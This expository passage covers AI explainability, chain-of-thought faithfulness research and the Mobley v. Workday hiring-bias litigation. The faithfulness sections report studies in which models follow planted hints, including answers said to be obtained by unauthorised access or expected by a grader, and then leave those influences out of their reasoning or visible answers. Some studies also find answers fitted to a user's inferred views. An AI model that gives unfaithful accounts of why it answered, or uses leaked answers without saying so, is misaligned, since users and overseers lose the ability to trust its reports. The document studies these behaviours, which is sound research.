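Others want to judge interpretability by whether it helps with a practical task. In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed choosing tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal, such as making models safer, and measuring progress by the model's behaviour on them. This avoids rewarding researchers for finding tidy features that turn out to be useless. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test but fail elsewhere. They mention feature-based detectors that stopped working when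 the data changed.

Both arguments seem right for different purposes. If a tool helps an auditor find a fault and the auditor then confirms it by experiment, it hardly matters whether the tool's account of the network was complete. But someone who relies on the tool to show that a model is safe in new situations needs to know why it worked. Lindsey and colleagues think their method may catch some dangerous behaviour, but that finding nothing should only slightly reduce concern, because the method could easily have missed the problem.

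### A language model with labelled concepts

Another response is to build models that are easier to trace from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Before it chooses a word, it passes its computation through a layer of concepts, many of which have labels that people can read. The word's score is a sum:

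score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Because the sum is exact, users can see how much each concept contributed without a separate substitute model. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept and observe the effect. To choose the labels, the team extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained another model to mark where they occur in the training text. Users can also trace Steerling-8B's output to words in the prompt and to similar training data. The model learned to handle missing words during training, so deleting a word to test its influence doesn't give it unfamiliar input, as blanking out parts of a picture in LIME can.

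Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers also found that the loss of performance from adding concepts did not grow with scale, and that larger versions relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder. This is good evidence that interpretability does not always require a large loss of performance, though the largest commercial models are far outside the range they tested.

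The approach makes only the last part of the computation readable. The concept layer contains 4 per cent of the weights, and most of the rest belong to a deep network that determines how active each concept is. A user could learn that "financial risk" raised the score of the word "refuse" without learning why the model associated financial risk with this applicant. The labels also need checking, because a concept called "financial risk" might respond partly to whether the applicant lives in a poor neighbourhood.

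### What a court or regulator could use

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application. An expert finds that features labelled with the applicant's religion were active, and that suppressing them turns the rejection into an approval. A court could reasonably treat this as evidence that those features affected the decision. It would still need evidence that the labels are right and that suppressing the features didn't disrupt something else. The expert could test for disruption by, for example, suppressing random features of similar strength and checking that the model still rejects the application.

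Often the expert can use an easier test that needs no substitute model or graph. If the application states the applicant's religion, the expert can change that word and run the model again. Tracing is more useful when the model may have inferred the religion from a name or an address, as Haiku inferred pre-eclampsia from symptoms, because deleting one word might not change the model's answer while other clues remain.

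A trace can't clear the bank in the same way. Suppose that an investigator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that religion affected the decision, and that tracing would reveal such an effect in a quarter of the cases where it exists and never raise a false alarm. If the trace finds nothing, the probability falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43 per cent

The quarter is an assumption, since the success rate for Haiku measures how often researchers gained insight, not how often they detected a particular influence. Still, if a method misses most effects, finding none is weak reassurance. A regulator would learn more about discrimination from running thousands of applications through the model with only the religion changed than from one graph in which religion doesn't appear.

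An outside expert can trace a model with public weights, but the owner of a commercial model like Haiku has to provide access or do the tracing itself. An owner that does its own tracing can choose which graphs to submit, so a regulator that accepts them as evidence should ask for the model version, the prompts, the interventions and the number of attempts that produced no usable explanation.

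## Whether a language model's own explanation is true

Tracing one answer through a language model takes an expert, special tools and access to the model's internal values. A user can instead ask the model why it gave the answer. The reply is called a self-explanation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes self-explanations as appealing because they are easy to get, use ordinary language and often look convincing. If they were also true, a bank customer or a patient might need no other explanation.

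The model produces an explanation the same way it produces an answer, one token at a time, from the text so far. No part of the software looks up which internal steps led to the answer and puts them into words. Some information from the earlier computation remains available, because the model goes on processing the earlier tokens, but ordinary training doesn't require the explanation to match that computation. As Madsen and colleagues point out, stated reasoning can be plausible without reflecting how the model produced the answer. Haiku could therefore add two numbers by one method and describe another.

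Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input, so it can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't. But a chain of thought can still leave out something that affected the answer.

### Adding a factor to the prompt

Nobody can list everything that affected an answer, so researchers add one factor themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it:

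1. Ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. Ask again with an added factor, such as "I think the answer is B".
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the explanation mentions the user's opinion.

Suppose a researcher does this with 100 questions. The factor changes 60 answers, and the explanation mentions it in 15 of those cases. The other 40 questions don't count because their answers didn't change, so the score is 15/60. By this measure, a quarter of the 60 explanations are faithful.

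The test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but it cannot rule out further omissions, because an explanation that mentions the user's opinion may still leave out other influences that nobody tested.

A model's answers can also change when the same question is repeated. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* retested models, without hints, on questions they had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 15 per cent right, and Claude Opus 4.1 got around 31 per cent. A hint towards the correct answer may therefore seem to have caused a change that would have happened anyway. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using questions that the model answers correctly without help and adding hints towards a wrong answer. It also leaves out the multiple-choice options, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by guessing.

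A factor can also influence a model without changing its answer. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, asked three small models the same questions hundreds of times, with and without a line such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)". If p is the probability of the suggested answer, the hint raised its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by roughly the same amount on average wherever p started between 10 and 90 per cent. If that amount were 1 (an invented figure), a probability of 10 per cent would rise to 23 per cent. The model would still give another answer in most single runs, and the standard test would record no influence.

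Suggestions attributed to the dog had almost the same effect as those attributed to a friend, and suggestions attributed to a professor had more. Two of the models became more likely to give the suggested answer even when the prompt described its source as never right. One model's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition," which may well be a faithful explanation of its answer even though it is a very bad reason for it.

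### Hints from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added biases, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The biases changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention them.

Companies have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether this text was more reliable, using six kinds of hint. In one, the user suggested an answer. In another, a black square marked the correct option in ten worked examples, and in a third, computer code appeared to reveal which answer the grader would accept. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the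 hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length isn't evidence that an explanation is complete.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The five kinds of written hint led the models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

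DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, almost double its 2025 result. Young used more explicit hints, and the model may have changed, but the score also depends heavily on what counts as a faithful explanation, and means little without that definition. In Young's main method, a judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and accepted any match. On the same texts, for hints from a professor, the first method gave 53.9 per cent and the second 97.3 per cent.

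The rerun of this test in *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work* covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so comparatively often, and their reasoning rarely mentioned the hint. A person designed the rerun, and an automated research system at Redwood Research carried it out. The result contradicts Anthropic's statement in September 2025 that it had no viable test of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because recent models no longer regularly followed the hints.

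All 30 models were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points on questions that a model never answered correctly without help. The author is about 85 per cent confident in the basic conclusions. However, the author could not reproduce the 2025 figures for DeepSeek-R1. Its faithfulness score came close to the published one when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same texts a much higher score.

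### What the user gets to read

Most of these results concern the reasoning, which users often don't see in full. The newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models in the rerun provided only a summary of their reasoning. If a summary omits a hint, an outsider can't tell whether the full reasoning omitted it too, and the user doesn't learn of it either way.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. They almost never appeared only in the answer. The most extreme case was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its 819 visible answers.

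| Hint | Reasoning acknowledges it, according to the judge | Reasoning contains the words but the visible answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| The question's data include an answer key | 69.9% | 55.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 56.2% |
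| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 62.7% |

The last row is the most worrying for users, because the reasoning usually mentions the stolen answer but the explanation they read often leaves it out. However, the word search is crude, since it counts words such as "source" and "evaluation" whatever they refer to. A brief answer may also omit the hint only because it omits most of the reasoning.

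The problem is subtler for people who use an assistant with access to their email. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's views and then asked for help with a related question, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and came either in the user's message or through a software tool. Depending on the condition, 43 to 58 per cent of the answers matched the user's views.

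The researchers then checked the reasoning for a stated intention to fit the answer to those views, a stricter test than checking for a mention of them. In all 15 models, such statements were less common when the model had to infer the views from raw material, and when the information came through a tool rather than a message. An instruction to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap between message and tool in seven models and widened it in four.

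An answer can match someone's views by coincidence, so in some cases where the reasoning doesn't mention those views, they may not have influenced the answer. Still, a user who asks for balanced advice may get advice fitted to views in old emails, and the reasoning is least likely to show this when the user never mentioned those views.

### Explanations that help to predict the next answer

Hints are artificial, and models might explain ordinary decisions better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. A model might decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation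 delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30 per cent.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from medicine, business and ethics. The gain ranged from 11 to about 37 per cent across the models. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer. This advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it suggests that self-explanations contain some information an outsider couldn't have guessed.

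Despite the average gain, some explanations were badly misleading. For the ten models whose rates the paper lists, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. The gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes cases but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. The study doesn't show that explanations would help patients or customers predict any better, because it tested only predicting models.

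These results fit with the experiments on hints. An explanation can describe the usual considerations fairly well and still omit an influence that shouldn't have been there. A person who suspects unfair treatment cares mostly about that influence. Mayne and colleagues offer some reassurance. In a task about predicting income, changing race or sex did not make misleading explanations more common, though changing education and occupation did. This result from one task doesn't rule out hidden bias elsewhere.

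*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a more direct search. In one of its tasks, a language model acts as a loan officer and approves or rejects applications from a set of 2,500 invented ones. The method looks for concepts that affect the decisions but that the model's reasoning doesn't mention. To decide whether an effect is real, it uses McNemar's test, which looks only at the decisions that changed. Suppose that changing the applicant's religion turns 40 approvals into refusals and 10 refusals into approvals. The test statistic is

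(40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18

A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a test statistic of at least 3.84. Testing 20 concepts requires a stricter threshold, about 9.1, because one of them might otherwise pass by chance. This effect would easily pass the stricter threshold. If the model's reasoning had openly mentioned religion, the method would not list it as a hidden bias, but the bank's problem would be just as serious.

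An applicant can also ask for an explanation that is easy to check. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* prompts a model for a small change to the input that would reverse its decision, then runs the model on the changed input. If a bank's model gives lower debts as a change that would have led to approval, the bank can lower the debts in the file and run the model again. If the model then approves the application, the change works, but the debts may not have been the only reason for the rejection.

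### Training models to mention what changed their answers

In July 2026, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues tried to train language models directly to give faithful explanations, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Under their causal definition, an explanation is faithful if it mentions a factor that changes the answer when added, or omits one that doesn't. The score for a whole set of questions is the correlation between whether adding the factor changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

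This measure also uses the cases that the standard test ignores. In the example with 100 questions, suppose the explanations mention the factor in 10 of the 40 cases where it changed nothing. That is a quarter, the same share as in the 60 cases where it changed the answer. A reader then can't use a mention to judge whether the factor changed the answer, and the correlation is zero. If explanations mentioned 80 of 100 influential factors and 20 of 100 irrelevant ones, the correlation would be 0.6.

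The definition has the same weakness as the "but for" test. If a missed payment is already enough for a refusal, adding high debts to the file doesn't change the decision, so I = 0. Training would then reward an explanation that leaves out the debts, even though the applicant needs to know about them.

Cheah and colleagues trained two models with eight billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Each question included an added factor, either a random word or an opinion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model generated 16 explanations per question. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential factor or left out an irrelevant one, and 0 otherwise. Training then made the explanations with higher rewards more likely. Half the examples contained an influential factor and half an irrelevant one, so always mentioning the factor would earn the reward only half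 the time.

| Model and factor in the test | Before training | Trained on this kind of factor | Same, on new sets of questions | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Training clearly improved explanations about the kind of factor it used. On new sets of questions, explanations about opinions also improved, much more for Qwen than for Llama, but explanations about random words barely improved.

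Training hardly helped with kinds of factor it hadn't covered. The one noticeable gain came after training on opinions, when Llama rose from 0.05 to 0.18 on random words. (The paper's text reverses this result, describing a gain on opinions after training on random words, but its table gives only 0.06 for that.) The poor transfer is a serious limit, because people who suspect discrimination usually want to know about an influence that nobody thought to include in the training.

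The gains may also overstate how much the explanations improved. The researchers determined which factors were influential before training and didn't measure how far the models' decisions changed afterwards. They counted an added word as mentioned whenever it appeared in the explanation. In one example, adding the word "tutorially" to an option made the model switch to the answer about checking that some directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation earned the full reward because it contained "tutorially". But it didn't present the word as a reason for the change, and it described someone giving directions "without worrying about making sure they are accurate", which contradicts the answer.

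A separate experiment trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a factor had changed their answer. They improved at this on familiar material, but their explanations still left the factor out. A model can therefore contain usable information about an influence that its explanations omit, and asking about that influence directly may sometimes reveal more than asking for reasons.

### People misreport their reasons too

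It may seem unfair to demand a complete causal account from a machine, because people can't give one either. An employer may be unaware of a bias. Two of the eight judges who tried out explanations of the Public Safety Assessment claimed to focus on the details but described deferring to the score. No judge or loan officer can produce a record of the brain activity behind a decision.

The usual reply is that people do more than report causes when they give reasons. A loan officer who refuses someone over a missed payment may have to explain why another customer who missed one still got a loan. The officer must then point to a relevant difference or admit a mistake, and lying under oath can be a crime. Giving the reason also commits the officer in later cases, since the next applicant who missed a payment can expect the same treatment, and one who didn't can object to a refusal.

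The reasons a language model gives for one answer do not bind it in the next. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contradicting that principle. A judge who did this in two cases would have to explain the difference on appeal. A user can ask the model to explain the contradiction, but that explanation will not bind its later answers either. Questioning the model may also change its answer, since models tend to move towards whatever the user suggests.

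Cross-examination is good at exposing lies and contradictions, but a loan officer with an unconscious bias can answer every question sincerely and consistently. A language model is easier to examine for such bias, because an auditor can rerun it with only the applicant's name changed.

A bank can also commit to an explanation in a way that its model does not. If it tells a customer that a missed payment was the reason for a refusal, it can adopt that reason as its own and promise to approve an otherwise identical application without the missed payment. The customer can then hold the bank to that promise, and the bank can check whether its model would approve such an application by deleting the missed payment and running the application again.

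## Employers and applicants screened by software

A bank that runs its own model and makes its own lending decisions can commit to a reason for refusing a loan. In hiring, one company often owns the model while another owns the applicants' data and makes the decision. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, shows how an applicant can fail to trace a rejection to its cause well before anyone examines the model.

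Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Workday say that more than 356 million applications went through it in 2024, along with more than 27 million job offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026, drawing on Reuters). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed the suit in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race from it.

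Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools look only at qualifications, and that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

### An agent or a spreadsheet

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She let the case continue on a theory of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists what a plaintiff must show: a significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal relationship between the two. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove a motive or explain how the practice produces the disparity.

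Workday didn't employ these applicants or reject them in its own name, so the plaintiffs argue that it acted as the employers' agent. Judge Lin found this plausible because employers had allegedly given Workday's tools part of the traditional work of hiring, including rejecting people. By contrast, she said, a spreadsheet maker wouldn't be liable if an employer used its software to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, because the employer chose the rule. In June 2026, she allowed related claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part* that a vendor there is directly responsible for its own part in screening, whether or not its customer is liable.

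On 16 May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. The group covers people who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The court gave that phrase three conditions:

- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

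Workday objected that the group had no members because the company makes no recommendations. The judge pointed to the company's website, which advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". She also cited Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with a job posting and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low. She left open whether a match below "strong" counts as a denied recommendation. The standard at this stage is lenient, and the order mainly let the plaintiffs notify others. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

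### Three questions about one rejection

An applicant who asks "Did the software reject me?" is really asking three questions, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the application scored? | A record that the feature was on, and the stored score | The employer owns the data, and Workday hosts it |
| Did the score cause the rejection? | What recruiters saw and did, compared with similar applications handled without a score | The employer |
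| What caused the score? | The model, and repeated runs on altered applications | The vendor |

A model's inner workings are relevant only to what caused an applicant's score. Someone could understand every weight and still not know whether a recruiter ever opened the page showing that score.

Most of the current dispute is about whether Workday's AI scored anyone. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises two filings Workday made on 10 November 2026. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants, covering race, sex, age and disability. The other asks the judge to break up the age group. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that none has shown an injury traceable to the company.

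This argument has force because the judge had defined the injury as losing the chance to compete on an equal footing, and the software did not take that chance from anyone it never scored. But applicants don't have the records that would show whether they were scored. In 2025, Workday told the judge that it can see which customers have switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score. The lack of evidence may therefore mean that most of the 15,000 were not scored, or only that nobody has checked their names against the records.

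A rejection within hours suggests that no person read the application closely, but it doesn't show that deep learning was used. The employer may have set a simple rule that a spreadsheet could apply, such as rejecting everyone without a particular licence.

### Whether the score made a difference

Workday also argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge its role job by job. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from the nearly 500 that hadn't.

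Comparing employers with and without the software is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it requires rejection rates rather than applicants' accounts. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024, so most applicants will report rejection or silence whether or not the employer uses the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers without the feature turn down 92 per cent of older applicants and employers with it turn down 96 per cent. The feature would have halved an older applicant's chances, from 8 to 4 per cent, but nearly everyone in both groups would still report being turned down. Even a comparison of rates could mislead if the employers that switch the feature on also tend to offer more competitive jobs.

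Mobley's record is weak evidence for the same reason. If each application has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the probability of 100 failures in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. Many people will therefore have such a record even if no software treats them unfairly.

Scores can influence hiring even when people make the final decision. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that preferred some races. When the AI was moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the AI's influence, though, because people would sometimes have made the same choice anyway, as judges in Dane County often did without seeing the Public Safety Assessment. To measure the influence of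 a hiring score, an employer would have to hide it from recruiters for a random share of applications, as the county did with its judges.

### Who holds the evidence

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' requests for two kinds of evidence from Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

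In one request, the plaintiffs asked Workday for the employers' applicant data. A party to an American lawsuit has to hand over only what it possesses or controls. Workday stores the data, but under its contracts the customers own it. The contracts let Workday disclose data under a court order, but the judge held that this permission doesn't amount to control, because Workday has no legal right to obtain the data on demand. When the plaintiffs subpoenaed other companies, some told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate.

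The other request was for Workday's tests of its own software for bias. The judge ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the code, data and results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests served to obtain legal advice, and no regulator had received them. The plaintiffs objected that engineers' code is not legal advice, that Workday had publicised its testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", and that it had given an outside auditor test data on one feature, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents employers. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June.

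Those tests may come closer than anything else to showing whether the software treats groups differently, and secrecy rather than complexity keeps them from the plaintiffs. This is proprietary opacity, as in *Loomis*, but with two owners. An employer considering the software is in a similar position. Workday told Reuters in a statement that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026), but a customer who hasn't seen the results has to take that on trust. Houston Harbaugh warn that if Workday relied on favourable results to defend itself in court, it would risk having to disclose the tests behind them.

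The plaintiffs obtained Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire. According to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), the court said that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". But data on one employer's staff can show little about the other 11,500 organisations that use the software.

### What group statistics can prove

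A court can find unequal impact without opening the model. Suppose that software recommends 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 200 of 1,000 Black applicants (invented numbers). The ratio of the two rates is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Under a rule of thumb in the federal Uniform Guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, using the overall rate of 25 per cent:

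z = (0.30 − 0.20) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 5.2

If the true rates were equal, a value above 2 or below −2 would occur by chance only about 5 per cent of the time, so the gap is almost certainly real. The calculation uses only the recommendations and the applicants' race.

The software may not have caused this gap. Suppose that it recommends 40 per cent of all applicants for office jobs and 10 per cent of all applicants for warehouse jobs, whatever their race. If two-thirds of the white applicants and one-third of the Black applicants want office jobs, the software again recommends 30 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants. As with the payday loans, a third factor produces the whole difference between the two groups. The statistician therefore has to compare people who applied for similar jobs, and preferably people with similar qualifications.

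Workday challenges this weak point in its filings. It says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age at all, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contain no ages. The lack of an age analysis is partly a result of who holds the data. In 2025, Judge Lin thought graduation years or work history could often stand in for age, but an expert needs the applications to use them. The plaintiffs answer the broader objection, that employers and applicants differ too much for one case, by pointing to a single recommendation system that affected them all. Judge Lin accepted this provisionally. She compared the case with one against the retailer Costco, in which some regions showed no sign of discrimination but the court still considered statistics for the whole country. On 9 March 2027, she will hear the plaintiffs' request for the larger classes and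 Workday's motion to break up the age group.

If a gap remains among similar applicants for similar jobs, the software might be marking down certain colleges, favouring phrases common among an employer's current staff, or penalising breaks in employment. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's AI learns from employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. A court can find unequal impact without deciding which explanation is right. It may need to decide later, because an employer can defend a practice with unequal impact by showing that the job requires it. An employer could more easily defend a preference for relevant skills than one for unbroken employment. An engineer would also need to know the mechanism to repair the software.

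One plaintiff had to suggest how screening software could detect her illnesses before her disability claim could proceed. Heather Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* reports that the judge dismissed the claim in March 2026 because the complaint didn't allege that the tools could detect her cancer and asthma. The amended complaint alleged that software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, and the judge allowed the claim in June.

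Group statistics also can't identify who was harmed. In the example, equal rates would have meant 100 more recommendations for Black applicants, but 800 of them went without one. If the bias only ever lowered scores, it cost each of the 800 a recommendation with an average probability of 100/800, or 12.5 per cent. The group has certainly suffered, yet hardly any member could show that, more likely than not, they would have been recommended but for the bias. The 2025 order partly avoids this difficulty. To ask the court to stop the practice, applicants need to show only that they couldn't compete on equal terms and intend to apply again. Claims for money may require a separate look at each person. (Some legal systems ease the burden by presuming a causal link in certain cases.)

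### Language models that read résumés

Researchers who run the software themselves can test it for bias by sending the same résumé through a model twice, changing only the name, and comparing the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with 14 language models, asking each for yes-or-no decisions on a phone interview across 24,024 pairs of résumés. The direction of the bias had reversed between generations of models. Only one of the 14 favoured names associated with white people, and it also favoured men's names. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an earlier audit of résumé-search software that found white-associated names ahead in 85 per cent of comparisons. An employer therefore can't assume that a test of last year's model, or of another vendor's, applies to the one it uses now.

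Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models which looked fair in simple tests became biased when the prompt included realistic recruitment details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the very best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent between otherwise identical candidates. The models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, the opposite of what Mobley alleges. The study didn't test Workday's products.

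The models could also infer race from clues such as an applicant's college. Some vendors remove personal information before scoring; *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) shows a résumé treated this way. That helps only if the software also removes less obvious clues, since "Morehouse College" would indicate race almost as clearly as a box marked "Black". The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either, so a recruiter who read the stated reasons for each decision would have found nothing wrong. Tests that plant hints in a prompt have found similar omissions.

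Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal values. They looked for a direction in the activations that differs between, for example, Black and white candidates, and set every candidate's position along it to the same value. If h is the list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1) and t is the chosen value, the edited activations are

h′ = h + (t − h·v) v

Suppose one candidate's position h·v is 3, another's is 1, and t is 2. The edit subtracts 1 along the direction for the first candidate and adds 1 for the second, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. Both positions are now 2, so this value no longer distinguishes the candidates in later layers. The edit typically reduced the bias to under 1 per cent, and always below 2.5 per cent, with little loss of performance in other tasks.

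This is an intervention, so it gives better evidence about what caused the biased decisions than the models' own explanations did. Information about race or sex along these directions must have affected the decisions, although some may also have affected them in other ways, which would explain the bias that remained. The experiment requires access to a model's internal values, which an employer renting software over the internet doesn't have. But any employer whose vendor allows test applications can change the names on them, which was enough to find the bias.

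### A right to see the score

Employers will run such tests only if they want to know the results, and applicants can't run them at all. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026 against another vendor of hiring software, applicants want the same rights over their scores that Americans have over their credit reports. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which grants those rights, also covers reports compiled for employers. A company that compiles them must show people their files on request and investigate any entry they dispute. An employer that intends to reject someone because of such a report must first give them a copy. The claim depends on whether an applicant's score counts as such a report.

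If it does, applicants will learn whether they were scored, which most of the 15,000 people in the Workday case apparently can't show. They could also correct a wrong job title or add a missing qualification, but like Loomis, they couldn't show that the correction would change the score. A right to have the corrected application scored again would let them find out without anyone having to explain the model.

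### What an employer should know and what US rules require

Before relying on a model's scores, an employer needs evidence that people with higher scores do the job better. It should also know how often the software recommends members of each group for the same kind of job, and whether changing a name, a college or a career break changes the result. It can learn all of this from records and test applications, without understanding the model's weights. For each decision it makes, the employer should record the score, the version of the software, who saw the score and what they did next. It could then tell a rejected applicant whether the software had scored them, and begin to find out whether the score mattered.

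CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate, before they sign a contract, for access to their own applicant and scoring data, the results of bias tests, and the vendor's help in lawsuits. The firm also points out that employers must already keep application records, and that a court or agency may infer unequal impact from missing data. Houston Harbaugh recommends that companies keep tests done for legal advice separate from those done to comply with regulations. That makes sense for a defendant, but it could mean that lawyers see the most thorough tests while the people who use the scores see only the routine ones.

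US rules require employers to learn only part of what they should know. Federal law bans discrimination in hiring whether or not software is involved, but enforcement has weakened. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, supported Mobley early in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still rely on it, and in March 2026 Judge Lin confirmed that job applicants can use it in age discrimination claims.

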